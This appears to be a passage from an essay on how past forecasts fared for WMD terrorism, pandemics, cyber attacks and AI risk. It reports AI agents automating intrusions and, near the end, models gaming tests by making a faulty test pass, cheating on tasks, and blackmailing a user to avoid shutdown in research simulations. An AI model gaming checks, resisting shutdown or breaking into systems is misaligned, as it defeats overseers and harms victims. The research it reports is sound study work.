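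Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) noted in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks the survey asked about had occurred. For chemical weapons, this depends on the threshold for counting an attack. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. The table shows how likely it was that no such biological attack would occur if the biological forecasts were right, and how those forecasts score.

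| Forecast of a major biological attack | Probability given | Chance of no attack | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years, median | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Within 5 years, average | 19.7% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Within 10 years, median | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Within 10 years, average | 32.6% | 67% | 0.11 |

Even on the highest of these estimates, a decade without an attack was twice as likely as a decade with one. The absence of an attack therefore does not refute an estimate of 20% or 33%, though people often reason as if it did. After four quiet years, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid, but a 20% estimate can be sound even if no attack follows.

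The quiet decade is still some evidence against the higher estimates. Suppose a sceptic had said 3% in 2005, and that a reader thought this and the panel's average equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, the odds between them become

$$\frac{P(\text{panel is right})}{P(\text{sceptic is right})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.674}{0.97} \approx 0.69$$

The reader's confidence in the panel should therefore fall from 50% to about 41%. If the same two estimates applied to each decade, it would fall to 5% after about eight quiet decades in a row.

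Booker and colleagues are harsher, calling the experts' predictive ability poor and arguing that, given the lack of attacks, the vast majority should have answered no higher than 10%. This judges the forecasts as if the outcome had been certain. They also calculate that, on the panel's five-year averages, there was roughly a 50% chance of three periods in a row without an attack, and conclude that using those averages is "no better than flipping a coin". But a 50% chance of what happened only means that it was unsurprising. Another of their calculations, given as an illustration, seems more reasonable. It uses the absence of attacks to lower the panel's ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%.

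Lugar's combined estimate counts more heavily against the panel. He took the answers to suggest that the chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack was as high as 70% over ten years. If no such attack occurred, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50%.

The respondents also estimated how many countries would join the nuclear powers. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, could count. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, 60 expected at least two new nuclear states. They were forecasting a number rather than a probability, so the outcome shows that their estimates were too high. The question concerned countries rather than terrorists, but the error is a reason to suspect that the same people's estimates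 of attacks were also too high.

How the respondents were chosen may help to explain this. Lugar, who had spent years promoting programmes to secure such weapons, chose experts whose opinions he valued and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. None of the respondents thought their own country was spending too much on non-proliferation.

The averages also hide a wide spread. Three respondents put the ten-year chance of a major biological attack below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more. Those four forecasts were refuted, or as nearly refuted as a single outcome allows. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, of which 94 gave figures from it but only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied.

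### "More likely than not" by the end of 2013

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress and chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent judged that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The director of national intelligence publicly endorsed this assessment within a month.

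No mass-casualty attack of this kind occurred. "More likely than not" could mean anything above 50%, so the Brier score is above 0.25, and 0.36 if the commissioners meant 60%. One miss at 51% is only weak evidence against the commission's judgment. However, Lugar's panel had put the combined risk over five years at no more than 50%, so even the lowest reading of the commission's forecast is at the top of a range that already looks too high.

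The commission's own assessment makes it hard to defend the forecast, a conditional label because of the word "unless", by saying that governments did act. In the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government's progress, Graham and Talent gave the United States an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had continued to grow. They were more positive about nuclear security. If decisive action prevented a biological attack, it must have come in the remaining four years or from outside the commission's recommendations, for example from military pressure on al-Qaeda. That is possible, but the commission would then have misjudged which safeguards mattered.

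The forecast rested on four grounds. Terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organisation to use them, and the spread of nuclear material and biotechnology was making them easier to obtain. All four could be true without an attack following within five years. The report card was also unclear about capability, the ground that mattered most for timing. It placed the development and use of biological weapons well within al-Qaeda's "present capabilities", but its next sentence made this depend on al-Qaeda recruiting skilled bioscientists. An attack could come at any time if al-Qaeda already had the capability, but if it still needed the scientists, forecasting an attack would first require forecasting their recruitment.

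Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, had doubts about what the forecast meant. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said it depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. A few weeks earlier, Graham had pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

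In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Barack Obama and a US senator. Nobody was hurt. US law treats ricin used this way as a biological weapon, so on a loose reading the forecast came true eight months before its deadline. Few people who read "weapon of mass destruction" in the headlines would have accepted that, because most understood the label to mean large-scale harm, although its wording required only a first incident.

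### A million casualties by 2020

In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against a prediction by the astronomer Martin Rees. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, quotes the prediction as "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the effect of a terror attack. Under the counting rule quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and the figure would be the highest from three health authorities.

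These terms were much more precise than those of the Lugar survey or the commission, and they set no minimum number of deaths. COVID-19 would have passed the threshold on deaths alone, since Ridley counts another 1.4 million confirmed deaths between the end of June and December 2020. But the terms included no way to decide whether an event was a "bioerror" if nobody could agree on how it began.

Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that neither he nor Rees had expected the cause of the pandemic to be so unclear. They agreed that Rees would win if it had a laboratory origin, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to settle the matter. In 2022 they borrowed a criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that the pandemic more likely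 than not began with a laboratory leak.

Ridley, who favours the leak theory, pointed out shortly before the deadline that most of these agencies had taken no position and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. No two of them are known to have made the statement in time, so on the revised terms Pinker won. (Both men's accounts date from before the deadline and therefore don't record a formal settlement.)

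The bet had become a forecast of what health agencies would say, much as the question about Millennium Prize Problems became one about what the Clay Institute would do. Pinker would win if the agencies said nothing. If the criterion had instead required two agencies to endorse an animal origin before Pinker could win, their silence might have made Rees the winner. Neither man seems to have thought the result reflected the evidence. Rees believed the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker, while expecting to win, put the chance of a leak at 60%.

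Most specialists think the virus that causes Covid-19 spread from animals rather than leaking from a laboratory. In WHO (2025), a 27-member scientific group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a leak, because China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the earliest known cases cluster around a market in the city, and virologists who study the question say there is "overwhelming evidence" for an animal origin. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and some US intelligence agencies favour an accidental leak with low to moderate confidence.

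Whether Rees's label held up depends on where the virus came from. If it came from a laboratory, the large-scale harm he predicted happened on time, and his warning is probably the most impressive in this section. If it came from animals, the predicted event did not happen by the deadline. An animal origin looks more likely on present evidence, but recording the label as a plain miss would claim more than the WHO's group does.

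Rees's reason for the prediction was that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. The bet could not test this separate claim about capability, whoever won. An accident at one well-equipped laboratory, for example, would not show that millions of people had the ability.

### Mirror bacteria, at least a decade away

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about "mirror" bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. The scientists thought such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They judged it was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical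 advances. They recommended that nobody try to make one.

This label is not due until December 2034, when its decade ends, and nobody has announced a mirror bacterium so far. The date warrants caution because it depends on several discoveries, as Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation did, and because AI might speed up the research.

The recommendation also makes the estimate harder to check. If scientists follow the advice, mirror bacteria will probably be created later than otherwise, or never. A reviewer who finds none in 2035 will not be able to tell whether the technical estimate was good or the restraint worked.

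Unusually, the group treated "at least a decade" as a chance, rather than a reason to wait, and sought agreement on limits before anybody had a career, a company or a weapons programme that depended on the work. The label covers only the capability. The harm that might follow is a separate forecast, which nobody can safely test by making the organism.

### Two to three years for AI help with biological weapons

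In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a US Senate subcommittee a much shorter time horizon. He testified that the AI tools of the time could supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards from developers and governments, AI would fill in all the missing pieces and make many more people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

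The label therefore pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. It was a conditional claim about capability, and "substantial" could mean almost any probability that is not tiny.

Developers began to act slightly before the window opened. In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, including filters to block help with biological and similar weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI took similar steps in July when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having high biological capability.

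Developers could no longer rule out the danger within the period Amodei forecast, but this does not prove him right, because both companies described their safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model would give significant help to people with a basic technical education. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were also judging their own products, and Anthropic was judging its own chief executive's forecast.

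Direct evidence comes from studies of uplift, and the results differ between written tasks and laboratory work. In an early trial, which OpenAI published in January 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers about creating biological threats by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND found that access to the AI models of the time made no significant difference to its teams' plans for a biological attack.

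By 2026, AI produced much larger gains on written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found novices with AI about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors found flaws in even the best plans and judged none fully workable. These tests differ too much from the 2024 ones to give a rate of progress, but they show clearly enough that AI's benefit on such tasks has grown.

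The mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI on its main measure. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so safeguards cannot explain this result, and "prevented" is the wrong label for novices using that summer's models. However, the trial ended only weeks into Amodei's window, and the models available by July 2026 were considerably better.

For novices doing laboratory work, the prediction seems not to have come true on time, or at least there is no public evidence that it had by July 2026. For trained people planning on paper, AI help had become substantial within the window, though it still did not supply "all the missing pieces". No biological attack that killed many people is known to have involved AI, but Amodei had not given a date for one.

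The condition complicates this a little, because the situation since 2025 matches neither of the two cases in the testimony. The largest American developers have put safeguards on the most capable models, but anyone can download some less capable models and remove their weak safeguards at low cost.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of what AI adds to the laboratory work of people who already have experience. They need less help than novices, so they would probably be the first to become dangerous with AI's assistance.

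The label left time to prepare, whether or not its date was right. In September 2023, two months after the testimony, Anthropic published the policy that later triggered its safeguards, and the protections were working about 20 months after that. If the company had treated the risk as ten years away and started in May 2025, the same lead time would have delayed the safeguards until early 2027, after Amodei's window had closed.

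## Cyber security: what was warned of and what came

Since 1991 American officials and experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over computer networks that would cripple the country. This is the best-known warning in cyber security, and it has never had a time horizon, unlike Amodei's warning about biological weapons, which covered two to three years.

### A warning without a date

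In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told a congressional committee that badly protected computers were an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen. He was among the first to use the comparison. Later that decade, the hacker group L0pht told a U.S. Senate hearing that a small, skilled and well-funded team could shut down communications and utilities.

Leon Panetta made the comparison with Pearl Harbor famous. At his 2011 confirmation hearing as defence secretary, he said that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack" on the power grid and on security and financial systems (Trautman, *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*, 2016). In a 2012 speech he described an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyse the nation. He said only that such an attack "could" happen, so no outcome can prove him wrong.

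Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase in their title through American debate from 1991 to 2016. They found that it largely kept the same meaning, which was catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure such as power and water. Government officials did the most to spread the warning, and news media repeated it uncritically, although it often came with little evidence and no clear attacker.

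In an article for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, Lawson and Middleton call the phrase a dangerous distraction because the United States was worrying about its power grid while Russia interfered in the 2016 election by stealing and leaking emails. This argument is weaker than their history of the phrase, because a study of what people said cannot show what they failed to notice. Their own evidence also shows that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was not distracted. Months before the Russian operation, he told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

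By late 2020, some people believed a cyber Pearl Harbor had already happened twice in two months, according to RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*. If informed people can't agree on whether the event has happened, the warning lacks a definition as well as a date.

### Has it already happened?

In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that no catastrophic cyberattack had ever occurred. He reserved the word "catastrophic" for events with mass effects, including casualties and destruction, and counted Covid-19 and California's wildfires among them.

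Several attacks did serious damage without reaching that level:

- Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel developed, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It became public in 2010, so a cyberattack had already caused physical destruction when Panetta gave his speech.
- Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour a year later.
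- NotPetya, malware that Russia's military released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. A US government estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.
- Criminals have repeatedly locked hospitals out of their own computers and demanded a ransom.

The hospital attacks also cast doubt on Lewis's statement that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack. In 2023 the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that such attacks had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. These deaths show up only when researchers compare death rates. Lewis also says that nobody died in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, but epidemiologists have estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The main claim still holds, since none of these attacks caused deaths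 on a catastrophic scale.

*Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) splits the comparison into three parts and rates seven incidents. An attack has a Pearl Harbor *goal* if the attacker wants to stop or delay something the victim plans to do. It is a Pearl Harbor *event* if it is unexpected and damaging, perhaps because of a technical innovation. It has a Pearl Harbor *impact* if it makes the public more willing to retaliate or to spend money on defence.

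| Incident | Goal | Event | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo data theft | No | Marginal | No |
| Theft of US government personnel files | Marginal | Yes | No |
| Equifax data theft | No | No | No |
| Sony Pictures hack | Yes | No | No |
| Marriott data theft | No | No | No |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian invasion of Crimea | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(Straub's discussion rates the personnel files as only a marginal event.)

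If a cyber Pearl Harbor only has to be surprising and damaging, it had happened by 2010, and the United States was one of the attackers. If all three parts are necessary, it came with Russia's campaign against Ukraine from 2014. No event has yet matched Panetta's description.

Panetta's description seems the fairest to use because it is what most listeners would have understood. Straub's only full match depends heavily on the military invasion of Ukraine, which would have alarmed Ukrainians without any hacking, and Straub concedes that the cyber attacks contributed only part of the effect. The seven incidents also come mostly from a magazine's list of the largest data breaches, an odd source for attacks on infrastructure, and they leave out NotPetya.

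### Why nothing worse has happened

Lewis gives three main reasons why no catastrophe has happened. Most states and all non-state groups lack the skill to cause physical damage. The few states that have it fear massive retaliation, and usually prefer spying and political pressure. Modern economies are harder to cripple than they look, because people repair damage and find ways around it.

On the first reason, Lewis notes that every year for more than a decade, people had predicted that non-state groups would acquire the necessary skills within two or three years. This is the clearest case of the pattern in the repeated surveys, where the predicted date keeps moving back.

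The second reason supports a narrower conclusion than Lewis's title suggests. If fear of retaliation prevents a catastrophe, the danger is real and the label holds only while the major powers are at peace. Lewis accepts this for Iran, which might use a destructive attack once it had decided on a major war with the United States. Straub points out that deterrence also depends on the victim knowing who attacked. Deterrence failed in 1941, when American commanders dismissed signs of the Japanese attack partly because they thought US forces were too strong for anyone to attack.

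The war in Ukraine is a partial test of whether deterrence explains the lack of lasting blackouts from hacking. Russia has had little reason to spare the Ukrainian power grid since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and it has attacked the grid with both malware and missiles. The missiles did far more damage. So deterrence can't be the whole explanation, and a lasting blackout is probably hard to cause by hacking alone. Defence is also part of the explanation. In April 2022, Ukrainian responders and a security company stopped malware aimed at high-voltage substations. That attack belongs under "prevented", though nobody knows how long the blackout would have lasted.

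The quiet record is also shorter than it sounds. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 35 years without a catastrophe, gives a 1 in 37 chance for the next year. For the next ten years, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \frac{36}{37}\times\frac{37}{38}\times\dots\times\frac{45}{46} = 1 - \frac{36}{46} \approx 22\%$$

This figure is crude and probably too high for a rare event, because the rule starts from even odds. The rule also treats 1991, when few power stations were connected to the internet, as equivalent to 2026. But the figure shows that Lewis's history alone can't justify treating the risk as negligible.

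### The harm that came instead

While officials waited for one major disaster, harm accumulated through theft and spying. Hackers probably working for the Chinese government stole 21.5 million background-check files from the US Office of Personnel Management. The files could help China identify American spies or recruit spies of its own. The Equifax theft exposed personal data on 148 million people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year, about 50 times the cost of the NotPetya attack.

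That figure is uncertain, and Anthropic says such costs are hard to estimate. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth as much. The FBI's total covers mainly American victims who chose to file complaints, so the true figure must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Even the reported losses exceed the damage from NotPetya, and losses on this scale recur every year.

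Clapper came closest to describing this in advance. In February 2015 he told Congress to expect a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks that would impose "cumulative costs" on the economy and national security. His forecast was good but short-range, since much of the harm was already under way. Spying over networks was older than the Pearl Harbor comparison. In 1989 the astronomer Clifford Stoll published an account of tracking a hacker who had broken into American military computers and sold information to the KGB. In 1991, a forecast of more such intrusions on a larger scale would have been more accurate than the forecasts of catastrophe.

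In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), George Smith challenged some of the evidence behind cyber security warnings. Officials had reached a widely quoted figure of 250,000 break-ins at the Pentagon in 1995 by multiplying about 500 reports by 500, on the assumption that victims reported only 0.2% of break-ins. Smith also pointed out that a lead writer of a Pentagon advisory report, which called for $580 million of research into computer security, was an executive at a company that sold computer security.

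Smith was right that no electronic Pearl Harbor was near, but he underestimated the harm hacking could do. He called two hackers who had entered US Air Force systems "time-wasting petty nuisances" and argued that serious sabotage would need an insider. Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts later showed how much damage a government team could do.

### The year-2000 fault

One computer danger had an exact date, 1 January 2000, when the many programs that stored years as two digits might read "00" as 1900. Programmers had known this for decades. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide finding and fixing the fault, and the day passed with few serious failures.

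The fault was real. Some shops' card machines had already failed in the late 1990s when customers presented cards that expired in 2000. A few systems also failed after the date change. The United States lost images from some of its spy satellites for at least several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages for months before anyone noticed, and gave more than 150 pregnant women a wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

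Italy and South Korea started their Y2K repairs late and spent relatively little on them, and many small businesses planned to repair systems only if they failed. Neither these countries nor these businesses suffered noticeably more than others. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded from comparisons like these that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because countries that spent less often relied less on old custom-written software, where the fault was hardest to find. They also benefited from repairs made for others, since a supplier that had corrected its product for American banks could sell the corrected version in Italy. For both reasons, late starters would probably have done well even if the early work had been essential.

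"Prevented" is the right label for large banks, pension funds and government offices, which would probably have had serious trouble without repairs. The predictions of general collapse look more like a false alarm, because even badly prepared organisations coped. How much of the money was wasted depends on how many systems organisations could safely have left unrepaired until they broke, which nobody tested on a large bank.

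The exact date was still useful because organisations could count back from it to decide when work had to begin, which nobody can do with a cyber Pearl Harbor. But it did not indicate how bad the failures would be. Serious failures also still happen without an attacker or a date known in advance. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) reports that at least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. Ageing equipment contributed to a nationwide halt to flights, and a software bug from July contributed to a Microsoft 365 outage.

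### Forecasts of automated hacking

Warnings about AI-enabled hacking have been easier to check. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The direction was right, but this was a safe forecast because attacks tend to increase anyway and the Centre didn't specify how large the increase would be.

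The UK government's forecast that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 also held up, but only narrowly if "by 2025" includes 2025 itself. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made a handful of important decisions.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 5 reported attacks involving AI in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may be due to journalists and security firms becoming keener to write about AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The shift from AI giving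 advice to AI carrying out parts of attacks is harder to explain by increased attention alone, though reporters may well prefer to cover the more autonomous attacks.

Expert opinion moved in the same direction. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents a year later.

### Mythos Preview and HAWK

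On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

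When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it is also advertising the product, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber security benchmarks into one index. On skill at exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey had also underestimated AI's hacking skills.

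The advance in *finding* flaws is less certain. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

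*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Some sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that they were comparing it with an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was much stronger. If other developers stayed on the trend, holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders a head start of roughly seven months. It is as hard to show whether this prevented major attacks as it was to show whether the year-2000 repairs prevented major failures.

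In July the same model helped to end HAWK's candidacy for a US security standard. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or file is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the paper was published, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

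Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack harmed no one. Larger keys would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete. Calling the harm "prevented" is easy to defend here, unlike in most cases, because public review exists to catch such weaknesses before anybody depends on the design.

It is less clear how much AI sped up the discovery of the weakness. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one cryptographer says that earlier human work had lacked only a modest step, and a person reached similar results later the same week. That suggests AI saved only a little time. But an attack is easier to find once people know that one exists, and the reviewers had not found the missing step in two years.

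### Attacks by AI agents in autumn 2026

On 25 September 2026 a hacker set AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites and left them to run on their own. Over the following weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, or about $50 per break-in, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

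Two months later Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Such attacks also led to unauthorised payments at Indian financial firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

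These cases cast doubt on another British forecast. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end "advanced" attacks were unlikely before 2027. The September campaign was automated from start to finish, or close to it. Whether it was advanced is debatable, because agents mostly exploit old weaknesses that organisations have failed to fix. The British agency says the change is in the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost. The forecast may therefore still hold if the campaign does not count as "advanced", but a company that took it as a reason to wait until 2027 could have been among the victims.

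The pattern resembles the earlier one. Anthropic's announcement drew attention to previously unknown flaws, but the first large wave of AI attacks came from cheap, repeated attempts to exploit known ones. The September hacker used DeepSeek and Claude Code, which anyone could get. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had already described cheaper and more numerous attacks.

Cheap agents also weaken the first of Lewis's reasons, that most attackers lack the skill. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from Lewis's institution, CSIS, describes Mythos as a sign that an era of autonomous attacks is arriving faster. But a catastrophe takes more than skill at breaking in, and the other two reasons don't depend on it. Criminals still gain more from stealing money than from cutting off a city's water, and engineers can still repair what breaks.

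Newer warnings also lack dates. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's supporters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become "a way of life". *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, refers to "the coming storm". The Swiss cases are better evidence of how far the threat has progressed. The agents got into the systems of two infrastructure operators and caused no major disruption, but nobody has identified the attackers, so it isn't known whether they tried to cause any.

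## AI risks once called speculative or imminent

The agents in the Swiss attacks were presumably doing what somebody wanted. During tests in the same year, other AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. Eleven years earlier, one of the field's best-known researchers had compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People expected other AI risks within a few years or a decade or two, but those risks came late or in a milder form, or have not come.

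### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview that he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might happen in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands. The interview is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub (2015) listed on 27 February 2015. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison in March 2016, this time about "killer robots".

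The remark combines a date (centuries away) with a claim about research (nobody can work on the problem productively yet). The date has not failed, since no AI has caused a catastrophe, but the quiet years since 2015 are weak evidence for it. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely every year and reaches even odds after $m$ years. The chance of twelve quiet years is then

$$P(\text{quiet}) = 2^{-12/m}$$

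This gives 96% if $m$ is 200 years and 72% if it is 25, so the record so far favours Ng's label over the much shorter one by only 1.3 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence for Ng's label, because the risk from a technology that keeps improving should be lower in the early years.

The claim about research became outdated much sooner. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems that researchers could study with existing methods. The paper did not directly contradict Ng, because it was about accidents and he was talking about AI that turns evil, perhaps with a mind of its own. But such accidents have turned out to be one way an AI system can do hostile things without being evil.

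### Specification gaming, from boat races to break-ins

One of the five problems was reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated goal in an unintended way. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own camera. Later in 2016, OpenAI described an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored about 20% more than human players.

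It is hard to find anyone who put a date on this risk. Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories from researchers who evolve computer programs, and wrote that people in their field often treated such behaviour as an obstacle to overcome rather than a result worth studying. So the early label, if there was one, concerned importance rather than timing. The behaviour already occurred in games and simulations, where it did no harm.

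By 2025, cheating was appearing in leading general-purpose models. That June, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. In simulations in 2025 and 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found more alarming behaviour, including models that blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, secretly changed code or helped with fraud. The researchers had built the simulations to be high-stakes, so the results show what models can do but not how often they do it.

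*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

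| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem with an empty record, after a first problem with an empty record | 32% |

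The 33% in the second row was mostly due to one sentence, which told teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Some agents may have thought the sentence described what the job really required. If so, they were resolving mixed instructions, which is less worrying than ignoring a clear rule.

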